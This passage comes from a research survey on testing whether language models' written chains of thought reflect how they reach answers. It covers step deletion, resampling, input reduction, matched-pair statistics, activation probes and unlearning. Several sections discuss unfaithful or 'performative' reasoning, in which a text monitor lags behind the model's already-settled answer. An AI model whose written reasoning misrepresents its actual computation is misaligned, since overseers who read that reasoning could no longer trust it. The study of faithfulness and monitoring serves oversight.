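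The paper also reports that support for the answer is concentrated in a few steps. On average, the three steps with the highest leave-one-out necessity account for 65% of the total. That is about the share they would have if the total were divided among ten steps at random. When a stick is broken at nine random points, the three longest of the ten pieces make up 63% of its length on average. The top three steps would account for only 30% if all ten scores were equal, which never happens.

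A share of the total also doesn't show how large the total is. Nikankin and colleagues found that deleting any single step from the full chain rarely had a noticeable effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Replacing the step with filler or a paraphrase gave the same result. In a chain like that, three steps could account for most of the measured necessity even though none of them was necessary.

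### Giving one model another model's core

To see whether cores are useful only to the model they came from, Chowdhury and Manocha gave cores from each of four models to the other three:

| Text given to the second model | Average steps | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 9.9 | 0.88 |
| Core | 5.2 | 0.85 |
| Random subset of the same length | 5.2 | 0.64 |

The core helps a second model nearly as much as the whole chain does, and considerably more than a random subset does. Two of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are missing from the paper's list of evaluated models, so it is unclear how the researchers produced these two models' chains.

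The result makes it unlikely that the cores consist of odd cues that trigger only one model's answer. It doesn't show that the models reason alike, because any competent model can follow a short correct derivation that it would never have written itself. If a core contains the answer, the second model can just copy it. A more demanding test would first remove all steps that give the answer and use only problems that the second model fails without help. It would also help to check whether the two models' cores for the same chain contain the same steps.

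### Replacing a step and letting the model continue

Deletion leaves the later steps as they were, and those steps often repeat what the deleted one established. Take this chain for the egg problem:

1. 4 boxes of 6 make 24 eggs.
2. So Ana starts with 24 eggs.
3. She breaks 3, so subtract 3.

Without step 1, the model can still read the 24 in step 2. But it could write 24 there only because it had worked out that number in step 1.

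Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid this problem by regenerating everything after the step they test. (This is a different team from the one behind METAMATH.) They apply the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which González and Nori used for conditions in a problem, to written steps. For a chain S with a correct answer *y*, and a chain S′ in which one step has changed, the score of that step is

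PNS = P(S leads to y, and S′ does not)

If the original chain is certain to give the correct answer, this reduces to 1 − P(S′ leads to y). The method works as follows:

1. Check that the whole chain gives the correct answer. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Take the next step and write an alternative to it.
3. Have a model continue from the alternative *k* times, without repeating the content of the original step or of what followed it.
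4. Have a second model judge each new chain for coherence as well as for its answer. The step's score is 1 minus the average judgement.
5. Keep the step if its score is above a threshold, drop it otherwise, and move on.

If seven of ten continuations succeed, the step scores 0.3. A low score means that the model can reach the answer by another route from that point. This is closer to a measure of whether the step mattered during the writing, but it doesn't establish whether the step mattered to the route the model actually took. The model may have relied on the step even though another route was available.

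On GSM8K, the method cut Qwen-2.5-72B's chains from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1's chains shrank from 29.7 steps to 6.1, and accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. In some settings, the method removed less from chains for hard problems. Qwen's chains for AIME, for example, shrank only from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

The gains in accuracy are weak evidence that shorter chains are better, because the procedure uses the answer key. The source of the gains is also unclear, since the printed algorithm prunes only chains that already lead to the correct answer and has no obvious way to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

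The training results are a fairer test. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned small reasoning models on 1,229 chains, either complete or pruned, and then let them write their own. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of steps in brackets:

| Model and problems | Before training | Trained on full chains | Trained on pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, CommonsenseQA | 37.6% (21) | 43.2% (28) | 47.2% (10) |
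| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.4% (77) | 81.6% (55) | 78.2% (33) |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.6% (77) | 82.8% (52) | 91.7% (36) |
| Phi-4-mini, MATH-500 | 85.8% (62) | 59.8% (66) | 86.7% (29) |
| Phi-4-mini, AIME 2025 | 30.0% (274) | 23.3% (359) | 30.0% (112) |

After training on pruned chains, the models wrote about half as many steps or fewer and were at least as accurate as before. They also usually did better than models trained on full chains, though the DeepSeek model on MATH-500 was an exception. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell sharply to 59.8% after training on full chains, which suggests that those chains were poor training material for it and make the pruned ones look better by comparison.

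Using pruned chains as worked examples in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.6% to 54.8% but lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's from 84.0% to 81.2%. Yu and colleagues note that the benefit depends on the choice of examples and shrinks on complex tasks.

### Redundant for the reader, useful to the writer

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that removable steps are a form of unfaithfulness, because they look significant in the text but aren't. The deletions can't establish this, because faithfulness concerns the process that produced the answer, and a step can be part of that process yet dispensable once the text is finished. Step 1, with its 24 eggs, is an example, and the chain would be less faithful without it.

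When a model recalculates a result and finds no mistake, deleting that check usually leaves the answer unchanged. In a different chain, the same kind of check may catch an error and save the answer. A study limited to correct chains mostly includes checks that found nothing or whose corrections are already in the text, so it will tend to underestimate the value of checking.

Failed attempts also look useless afterwards. Suppose a model tries to factor an equation, fails, and switches to a formula that works. A search can delete the factoring attempt, because a reader needs only the formula. But the model may have switched to the formula because factoring failed. The shortened text supplies the right method, so the model no longer has to find it.

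Finally, a step may look removable because the model can redo it without writing it down. If the model is given "24 eggs" and "subtract 3" and must answer immediately, it can do the subtraction internally. This shows that the model could answer without the written step during the test, but not whether it used the written step or subtracted internally the first time.

Chowdhury and Manocha more cautiously call their aim "behavioral rather than mechanistic" and don't claim that deleting steps reveals the model's internal computation. As evidence about behavior, the results of both studies show that a finished chain usually contains far more than the model needs to reproduce its answer, and that no single step is likely to be indispensable. Someone checking the reasoning could reasonably start with the core, as long as they remember that another search might have produced a different one.

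To show that a step was unnecessary when the model wrote it, a researcher would have to prevent the model from writing it and let the model continue. If the model succeeded just as often without writing the same content later, the step was probably unnecessary at that point. The method of Yu and colleagues comes close to this, although it depends on a second model's judgement of the new chains. Training on shortened chains is a less direct approach. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* also reports that a model trained on its own chains with half of the steps removed wrote shorter chains and performed about as well. But training changes the weights, so a retrained model that manages without certain steps may have learned to do internally what the original model had to do in writing.

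## Whether a changed input still tests the same ability

Reversal, inversion and deletion tests all compare a model's answers to two inputs. An unexpected difference between the answers may have a cause unrelated to the reasoning under study. The changed input may be unlike anything in the training data, be worded more awkwardly, or pose a harder problem.

These possibilities don't affect the tests equally. The reversed question "Does Ben have more eggs than Ana?" is as ordinary as the original. An inverted problem can read naturally and still be harder than the original. Deletion is the most likely to produce off-distribution inputs, though that depends on what is deleted. The egg problem is still a normal word problem without the sentence about the broken eggs, but nobody would write it with every second word missing.

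### Questions cut down to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened questions using a method they call input reduction. They deleted words one at a time, choosing words whose removal hardly lowered the model's confidence, and continued as long as the answer stayed the same. In one example, the question was what Tesla spent Astor's money on, and the answer in the accompanying passage was his Colorado Springs experiments. The model still gave this answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

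The models, which predate today's large language models, answered questions about passages or images, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. The reduced texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words, depending on the task. When people were given the reduced texts, their score on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. Asked to choose between a reduced text and a randomly shortened one of the same length, people showed no clear preference overall.

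"Did" is a sufficient set for the Tesla question, but it would be strange to call it the model's reason for the answer. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, because the model was trained only on complete questions and never learned to assign low confidence to fragments. They then fine-tuned the models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, but the average length of a reduced question about a passage rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

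Some reductions point to a fault in how a model handles the complete question. One passage says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. Deleting "Broncos" left the model's answer and confidence almost unchanged, although the question no longer identified a team. This doesn't establish that the model ignored the name when it was there. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test that, because it gives an ordinary question with a different answer. If the model still named the Broncos' practice ground, it would be ignoring the team's name.

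### Five percent of the pixels

A fragment that makes no sense to people may still contain real information. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the search for sufficient input subsets to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to the network's decision and masked the rest. As a control, they kept a random 5%. They also trained new networks on nothing but such subsets. These are the accuracies for one type of network:

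| Pixels shown | Network trained on full images | New network trained on the same kind of subset |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | |
| 5% chosen by the search | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5% chosen at random | 10.0% | 50.3% |

Four people who tried to classify the chosen subsets averaged 19.2% accuracy. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

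The bottom row supports the off-distribution objection. The original network did no better than guessing on random pixels, but a network trained on such images classified half of them correctly. The images still contained information about the correct class, but the original network couldn't use it in that form. Testing only the original network would have overestimated how much information deleting the pixels removed.

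The middle row supports the opposite reply, that small sufficient sets can reveal real shortcuts. A new network learned from the chosen pixels to classify other images, which it couldn't have done if those pixels had merely triggered a quirk in the first network. On ImageNet, a larger collection, some of the shortcuts are recognisable. The sufficient pixels for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table, and those for a giant panda included bamboo. A network that relies on bamboo will do well on a test set in which pandas sit among bamboo, so its accuracy won't reveal the shortcut.

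The retraining result shows that the chosen pixels are informative, but not that the original network relied on them when it saw the whole image. For both training and test images, the search chose pixels to support the class that the original network had predicted from the full image. The choice of pixels could therefore pass on that prediction, just as a person can convey an answer by choosing which words of a page to leave uncovered. The new network's accuracy is almost identical to the original's, which fits this explanation.

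### How a model reacts to missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the difficulty to what the model learned about blanks. Suppose a researcher trains a network to label single words as positive or negative, then measures the importance of the word "awful" by replacing it with a mask symbol:

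importance = p(negative | "awful") − p(negative | mask)

The mask symbol never appeared in the network's training data for this task. The network's response to the symbol, and therefore the importance score, depends on things like the random numbers training started with. Two networks that had learned exactly the same thing about "awful" could give it different scores.

In earlier work, Hooker and colleagues argued that a researcher can't tell whether performance drops because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause isn't ambiguous for one trained network, since the researcher replaced the words and the prediction changed. They object that people take an importance score to reflect what the network learned from data, when it partly reflects accidents of training.

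To measure how much the deletion method matters, researchers removed the same randomly chosen words from texts in five ways, such as cutting them out, replacing them with a mask symbol or preventing the network from attending to them. The choice of method alone changed accuracy by as much as 10 points, which is a reason to repeat a deletion test with a second method.

They then trained networks on ordinary texts along with copies from which they had removed at least half of the words. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points. It also changed which subsets of words looked sufficient on SNLI, the sentence-pair task. There, the best subsets from a random search had made the standard network 1.5 points more confident on average than the full text did. After the new training, such subsets left it 15.4 points less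 confident. The change was small on the other datasets, so the strangeness of the shortened texts accounts for much of the apparent sufficiency on SNLI but little of it elsewhere.

The random search was a demanding control because it tried many random subsets and kept the best, with the same computing budget as the more elaborate methods. Only one other method, which Hase and colleagues designed themselves, consistently beat it. A single random deletion is much easier to beat, and a method that outperforms only that may do so because it tried more subsets.

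Researchers disagree about how a model should respond to a fragment of a text. Hase and colleagues trained networks to give the original label even when most of the text was missing, while Feng and colleagues trained theirs to give low-confidence predictions. Both approaches make fragments familiar inputs, but the sufficient sets then describe the retrained model rather than the original. The same is true of Bassan and colleagues' networks.

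### Logic puzzles with adjustable difficulty

For inverted problems, the main worry is difficulty. A researcher who generates problems from a formal recipe can set the difficulty instead of estimating it afterwards. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, did so with 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of either-or statements, and the task is to decide whether they can all be true together. For example:

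- Not x, or y.
- Not y, or not x.
- x, or z.
- Not z, or x.

If x is true, the first statement requires y, and the second then requires x to be false. If x is false, the third requires z, and the fourth then requires x to be true. So the list is contradictory. Changing the fourth statement to "not z, or not x" makes it satisfiable, with x false and z true.

A generator can lengthen the chain from x to its opposite without adding a new kind of step. As Es-Sebbani and colleagues argue in their conference slides, a computer can solve any 2-SAT problem in time proportional to its length, so a model's failure isn't due to the enormous searches that some logic problems require.

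They tested seven open models on ten formulas per setting, each in six wordings. These are the results for three of the models:

| Problem and score | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, 5 statements: right decision | 0.0% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Contradictory, 20 statements: right decision | 18.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Contradictory, 100 statements: right decision | 20.0% | 76.7% | 40.0% |
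| Satisfiable, 50 statements: right decision | 93.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Satisfiable, 50 statements: values that work | 0.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Llama scored 93.3% mostly because it tends to answer "satisfiable", which it also did for 88.3% of the contradictory lists. Asking for the values of the variables reveals this, because a model can't guess a whole set of them. The last row is a strict measure, though. A model that set each of 40 variables correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

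In the same study, accuracy changed little across the six wordings of the statements, such as sentences about team membership or locked doors. But when a language model rewrote each statement as a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story, accuracy fell by about 25 points, even though an automatic check had confirmed that nearly all the paragraphs preserved the logic. Rewriting a problem in natural prose can therefore make it considerably harder even when its meaning stays the same. ReverseMath would be a fairer test if the model that rewrites its inverted problems also rewrote the originals.

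Length also affects accuracy. Adding irrelevant statements to a satisfiable list lowered accuracy, so deleting irrelevant text might raise it just by leaving less to read. But length is not the only factor, since in one family of problems, 20 essential statements with 30 irrelevant ones could be easier than 50 essential ones. The order of the statements also affected accuracy, and in that family a random order was easier than the orderly one.

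### Word problems with a formal check

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *X-RAY*, extend formal control to word problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A language model translates each problem into code. The system then varies the code and describes its difficulty with four numbers:

- how many conditions a solution must meet at once
- how deeply the problem nests its steps or conditions
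- how strongly the conditions depend on one another through shared quantities
- how many dependent steps lead to the answer

A solver must confirm that each new problem has exactly one answer. This check serves the same purpose as the ambiguity filter for reversed question pairs.

Scores on the new problems were much lower and separated models that the old ones couldn't:

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new | Physics, original | Physics, new |
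|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 80.0% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 80.5% | 79.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 66.3% | 76.1% | 43.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 98.1% | 71.3% | 88.9% | 45.5% |

The drops do not measure the share of the original scores that came from recall, because Gao and colleagues deliberately made many of the new problems harder. A model that recalled nothing would also do worse on those. Measuring recall would require new problems with the same four difficulty numbers as the originals.

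They also report that models cope well with added conditions that narrow down the solutions, and badly with changes to the structure of the problem. One of their examples shows how hard it is to compare the two. It asks how many numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. The answer is 28. The first added condition is that the sum of the digits must be prime. The digit sum of a multiple of 3 is also a multiple of 3, so the sum must be 3, which leaves only the number 3. The second added condition, that the digits never decrease, then changes nothing. The added conditions make this problem easier for anyone who notices the rule about digit sums. With other divisors the conditions have more effect, but the number of conditions clearly doesn't measure difficulty by itself.

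Their example of a structural change asks for the fewest 5-cent stamps in a set of exactly 20 stamps, worth 1 or 5 cents each, that can make every amount from 1 to 100 cents. As printed, the problem has no solution. Twenty 5-cent stamps reach 100 cents but can't make 1 cent, and replacing even one of them with a 1-cent stamp lowers the total to 96. The solver's check is meant to catch problems with no solution, but it can only check the code. The system relies on a language model to judge whether the code and the text describe the same problem.

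### Chance differences within pairs

Even when the original and reversed versions of an item are perfectly matched, a model will sometimes solve one and fail the other. If it solves 70% of the items in each version and the two results are independent, it will solve both versions of 49% of the items (0.7 × 0.7), neither version of 9%, only the original version of 21% (0.7 × 0.3), and only the reversed version of another 21%. This model has no more trouble with reversed items than with originals, although the items it solved only in the original form could look like recalled answers if they were listed on their own. The results would be evidence that it has more trouble with reversed items only if it solved more items in the original form alone than in the reversed form alone.

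In practice the results are rarely independent, because a hard item tends to be hard in both forms. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, express this for pairs of logic problems:

P(both right) = r₁ · r₂ + covariance

Here r₁ and r₂ are the accuracies on the two versions, and the covariance is positive when success on one version goes with success on the other.

The following invented counts show how to test for an imbalance in 100 pairs:

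| | Both right | Only original right | Only reversed right | Both wrong | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 100% |
| Model B | 55 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Model C | 65 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 0.006% |

Model B solves 80 originals and 65 reversed items. The 65 pairs with two right or two wrong answers favour neither version, so the test ignores them. That leaves 35 pairs. If the reversed form were no harder for the model, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. A split of 25 to 10, or a more uneven one in either direction, occurs in about 1.7% of such series of tosses. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. A quicker version, where *b* and *c* are the two unequal counts, is

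(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 10)² / 35 ≈ 6.4

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time. Model C has the same two accuracies as model B, but its results are stronger evidence because all 15 one-sided pairs fall on the same side.

A significant imbalance shows that the reversed items are harder for the model, but not why. The researcher can run the same test on pairs that differ only in wording. If paraphrasing also produces a split of 25 to 10, reversal probably isn't the cause. The test also requires the pairs to be independent. Answers to six wordings of the same formula are not, so Es-sebbani and colleagues averaged the results for each formula before testing for significance.

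Zhang and colleagues built closely matched pairs from 3-SAT, a harder relative of 2-SAT with three options per statement. They made each contradictory list satisfiable with a single edit, such as negating one term. With 25 or more variables, nearly all models were right about half the time, but they often got both answers right in fewer than 20% of pairs. Random guessing would give 25%. Most of the models called nearly everything satisfiable, which leads to a score below that. Single edits keep length and wording almost constant, but they don't equalise difficulty, because a solver can show that a list is satisfiable by finding one set of values that works but must rule out every set to show that it is contradictory.

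### When the changed items become training data

A test is informative when a system that reasons is more likely to pass than one that uses a shortcut. Suppose that 90% of reasoning systems and 30% of shortcut systems would pass an inversion test. A pass then triples the odds that the system reasons. If developers train on inverted problems until 95% of reasoning systems and 90% of shortcut systems would pass, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.06. A failure also becomes less informative, because shortcut systems were seven times as likely as reasoning systems to fail before the training (70% against 10%) and are only twice as likely after it (10% against 5%).

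In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 logic problems that take at most three steps. The models were nearly perfect on new problems from the same generator. On two other problem sets, accuracy dropped when they repeated some of the premises, and by as much as 14 points when they moved the simplest premises to the front, though neither change affects the logic. Adding such variants to the training data narrowed the gaps, but the model trained with varied premise positions did worse than before on the hardest problems in one of those two sets. Training had largely fixed the weakness that the test measured, but the models still seem to rely on superficial patterns.

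Generating fresh problems doesn't fully prevent this. Gao and colleagues call their method contamination-free because a model can't have memorised problems that didn't exist when it was trained. But they also recommend the method for training. After they fine-tuned one 9-billion-parameter model on verified solutions, its success rate on grade-school problems rose from 43% to 77%. The model may have become better at reasoning, or it may have learned the forms that the generator tends to produce. Testing it on more problems from the same generator can't show which happened. Testing it on a transformation absent from the training data is more likely to.

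A model that has often seen incomplete texts in training no longer processes them as unusual inputs, so its sufficient sets in deletion tests are easier to interpret. But the same training gives it practice at detecting a missing essential premise, which is a problem when that is the ability being tested. Researchers should therefore prefer a model familiar with deletions when studying which parts of an input it uses, but they need a model that has never been trained on a new form of problem to test whether an ability extends to that form.

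## Whether the behaviour reveals the computation

Even if a test used ordinary inputs, matched the difficulty of each pair and included enough pairs to rule out chance, more than one way of computing the answers could still produce its results. This is the main argument that behaviour alone can't settle how a model reasons. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases where the same evidence fits several explanations.

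### A table and a calculator

Suppose a test covers the 324 egg problems with 1 to 9 boxes, 4 to 12 eggs per box and 0 to 3 broken eggs. Deleting sentences in every possible combination gives 5,184 texts, including the complete ones. Masking each of the three numbers in turn gives 972 inverted problems. Comparing two people who each own up to 108 eggs adds 11,664 questions.

One system looks up its answers to these 17,820 questions in a table, and another calculates them from the numbers in each question. Both answer every question correctly, and both reply "not enough information" when an essential sentence is missing.

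A lookup table of stored answers fails on any problem it leaves out, but a longer table could include that problem, so no finite test can rule out every table. In practice, the table needed is often too large for a model to store. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model with a trillion weights couldn't store all their products. A model that correctly multiplies a random sample of these pairs without outside tools must be using some procedure.

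A model's answers don't show which procedure produced them. Multiplying 4 by 6 gives the same result as adding four 6s, and the two methods agree for all whole numbers, so even unlimited test questions couldn't distinguish them by their answers. A model may also store common results and calculate the rest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could tell their model's forward and backward methods apart only because it wrote out its working, and written working may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

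### Cutting the chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for more evidence by stopping a model partway through its chain of thought and asking for its answer. If this early answer matches the one it gives after the full chain, the model may have settled on the answer before writing the remaining steps.

They summarised the results as the area over a curve showing how often the early answer matches the final one as the model gets more of its chain. If the early answer matches 90% of the time from the start, the area is at most about 0.1. If the match rises steadily from 25% (guessing among four options) to 100%, the area is 0.375. A larger area suggests that the answer depends more on the written steps.

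In a companion test, researchers replaced one step of the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. A changed answer is clearer evidence that the text affects the answer than an unchanged one is that it doesn't, since the model may have either ignored the step or corrected the mistake. When the mistaken reasoning led to a number that wasn't among the options, the model often chose the closest option, as one would expect if it was following the text.

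### Activation probes for important steps

These early-answering tests are still behavioural, whereas an activation probe uses the model's internal state. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the steps that their deletion search kept in the cores from those it dropped at the outset because they had no influence on the answer. They left out the remaining steps, which makes the task easier. The probe was a small two-layer network that received each step's activations from every layer of the language model, averaged over the step's tokens.

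The probes scored between 80% and 84% for all five models on both sets of problems, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps by reading the text, scored at most 60%. A left-to-right model computes a step's activations before it writes the next step, so the activations indicate that a step will matter before the model writes the steps that rely on it.

The search that produced the labels had used influence scores calculated inside the same network, so the probe might just have recovered those scores. To check this, the researchers trained new probes on labels from the search that deleted steps in random order. These probes were 74.9% to 82.6% accurate. Accuracy was 2 to 6 points lower than before on MATH-500 and about the same on HARP, so the influence scores explain little of the result. Probes trained on random labels were 50% accurate, as expected.

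The gap between the probe and Gemini exaggerates the advantage of activations over text. The probe was trained on many labelled steps, while Gemini was given only a definition. That definition was also about whether later sentences would lose their logical support, whereas the labels depended on whether the model could still answer immediately. Text classifiers trained on the labels scored between Gemini and the probe. The probe's scores may be slightly too high, since they are the best it reached on the evaluation steps during training. The paper also describes splitting the data by step rather than by problem, so the probe may have trained on other steps from the same chains.

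The text and the weights together determine the activations, so in a strict sense the activations can't contain anything more. The probe shows that the network has put the information into a form that a small classifier can use. This information doesn't seem to be specific to the model that wrote the chain, because the probes did about as well when a different model read the chain and supplied the activations. The probes may be detecting a property of the derivation that any capable model encodes when it reads the chain. Even a network with random weights gave better-than-chance results, so some of the signal is superficial.

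The models may make similar judgements but still encode this property differently. Nikankin and colleagues used a linear map to translate one model's activations into another's, then applied the second model's probe. On HARP, accuracy was between 50% and 69%, compared with 77% to 81% without translation. However, they note that the translation may have lost the relevant information.

### Answers that are available early

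Nikankin and colleagues excluded problems that a model could solve without reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, included such problems and asked when the final answer becomes available. Their study, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. At each point in a chain, they obtained the answer in three ways:

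- An activation probe predicted which option the model would finally choose.
- A prompt forced the model to answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it had settled on, or replied "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning of the chain, while the monitor caught up later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", because the model keeps writing as if it were deliberating when its answer is already available. Their measure compares how fast the accuracy of each method rises along the chain. A value near zero means that further text helps the monitor about as much as it helps the other method:

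| Model and comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose values on hard questions are still more than half those on easy ones. Results also vary with model size. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning chain.

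An answer that is available early may still change as the reasoning continues. Goodfire's summary of *Reasoning Theater* describes a test in which researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's choice as the answer. On MMLU, this cut token use by 68% and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 80% on MMLU. Most of the omitted text therefore made no difference to the answer. The small loss on MMLU may mean that later reasoning sometimes corrected a wrong answer, or that the probe sometimes misread the model's answer.

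Remarks such as "wait" and "aha" are harder to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, they appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but Goodfire's summary says they are twice as common in low-confidence responses as in high-confidence ones, a much weaker pattern. Individual remarks didn't reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's prediction. A "wait" is some evidence that the model is uncertain about the question, but poor evidence that it changed its mind at that moment.

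Probes that combined activations from the whole text so far were right 88% of the time on MMLU, averaged over all positions. Linear probes that read a single token never exceeded 32%, and guessing would score 25%. So information that a simple probe fails to find may still be in the activations.

### Resampling a sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) replaced a sentence and regenerated the rest of the chain, as Yu and colleagues did, instead of deleting the sentence from a finished chain. The study used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, and the chains averaged 144 sentences.

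For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 from just before it. From the second group, they kept those whose replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning. The importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original)

They also measured each sentence's importance by early answering, which forces the model to answer just before and just after the sentence and measures how much its answers change. Calculations changed the answers most, while resampling gave the highest scores to sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reconsidered something earlier.

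For example, one of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, and the model first pursued the answer 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which needs only three digits, so the answer is 19. If a sentence such as "let me check this by converting the number" leads the model to find the error, resampling that sentence could change the answer. The calculation that follows may be just as necessary, but after that sentence the model will probably write the calculation again if it is resampled. Forced answers would change only after the calculation, because until then the model doesn't have the result.

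A low resampling score can mean either that a sentence was useless or that the model was almost certain to express the same content anyway. Leave-one-out necessity is similarly ambiguous, but it tests whether the model needs to be given a sentence, whereas resampling identifies where its reasoning could have changed.

Resampling also examines only the model's output, so Bogdan and colleagues added two internal measures. Using the first, which tracks attention, they found that certain parts of the network focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling those parts lowered accuracy more than disabling others at random, which is evidence that the model uses them. The second measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how the probabilities of later sentences change.

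### Unlearning a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model's weights instead of the text. They trained the model to forget the information in one reasoning step, then asked the original question again without a chain of thought. They counted the step as faithful if the answer changed, because the answer apparently depended on what the step expressed. They tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found that unlearning key steps frequently changed the answer. After unlearning, the models also wrote chains of thought that supported different answers. The steps this method identified as important were often not the ones people found plausible.

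*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) explains that the unlearning method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Nikankin and colleagues selected problems in nearly the opposite way, so hardly any problem could qualify for both studies, although Tutek worked on both. The unlearning results concern knowledge behind answers that the model can give directly, while the deletion results concern answers that it has to work out.

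A whole chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, so long chains are more likely to pass. If each round of unlearning had a 5% chance of changing the answer through unrelated damage to the weights, a chain of ten steps would pass 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) even if none of its steps mattered. The training includes a constraint to limit such damage, and unlearning irrelevant sentences of the same length would show how much remains.

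### Recovering the graph of a proof

Premises and conclusions often form a branching structure instead of a single line. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure in activations. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows, with no path that leads back to its starting point. In their graphs, each point is a statement, and the arrows run from premises to the conclusions they support.

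One of their problems asks whether Fiona is nice. She is cold, and the rules say that cold people are green, green people are young, green and young people are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice. The statement that she is green supports the conclusion both directly and through the longer chain.

The researchers gave Qwen3 models the facts, the rules and one statement from the proof at a time, but not the whole proof. Linear probes predicted each statement's position in the proof, how far apart two statements were, and whether an arrow joined them. In a worked example, the probes on the best layer recovered five of six arrows and added few false ones. Results were much worse when the probes used only the statement without the rules or only a list of its words, and close to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels. The structure became clearer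 as a model wrote a solution that ended correctly, but its clarity changed fairly little during solutions that ended wrongly.

To test whether the model uses this structure, Zhong and colleagues altered its activations during reasoning so that the probes' output moved closer to the correct graph. They ran 121 previously failed problems three times each:

| Intervention | Correct runs out of 363 |
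|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| After 384 tokens | 63 |
| After 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 |
| After 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 |

On problems the model had originally solved, the number of correct runs barely changed (332 without steering, 331 to 336 with it). If all the runs were independent, a difference as large as 47 versus 63 would arise by chance about one time in ten, and one as large as 47 versus 73 would be unlikely. But the runs aren't fully independent, because the same problems recur.

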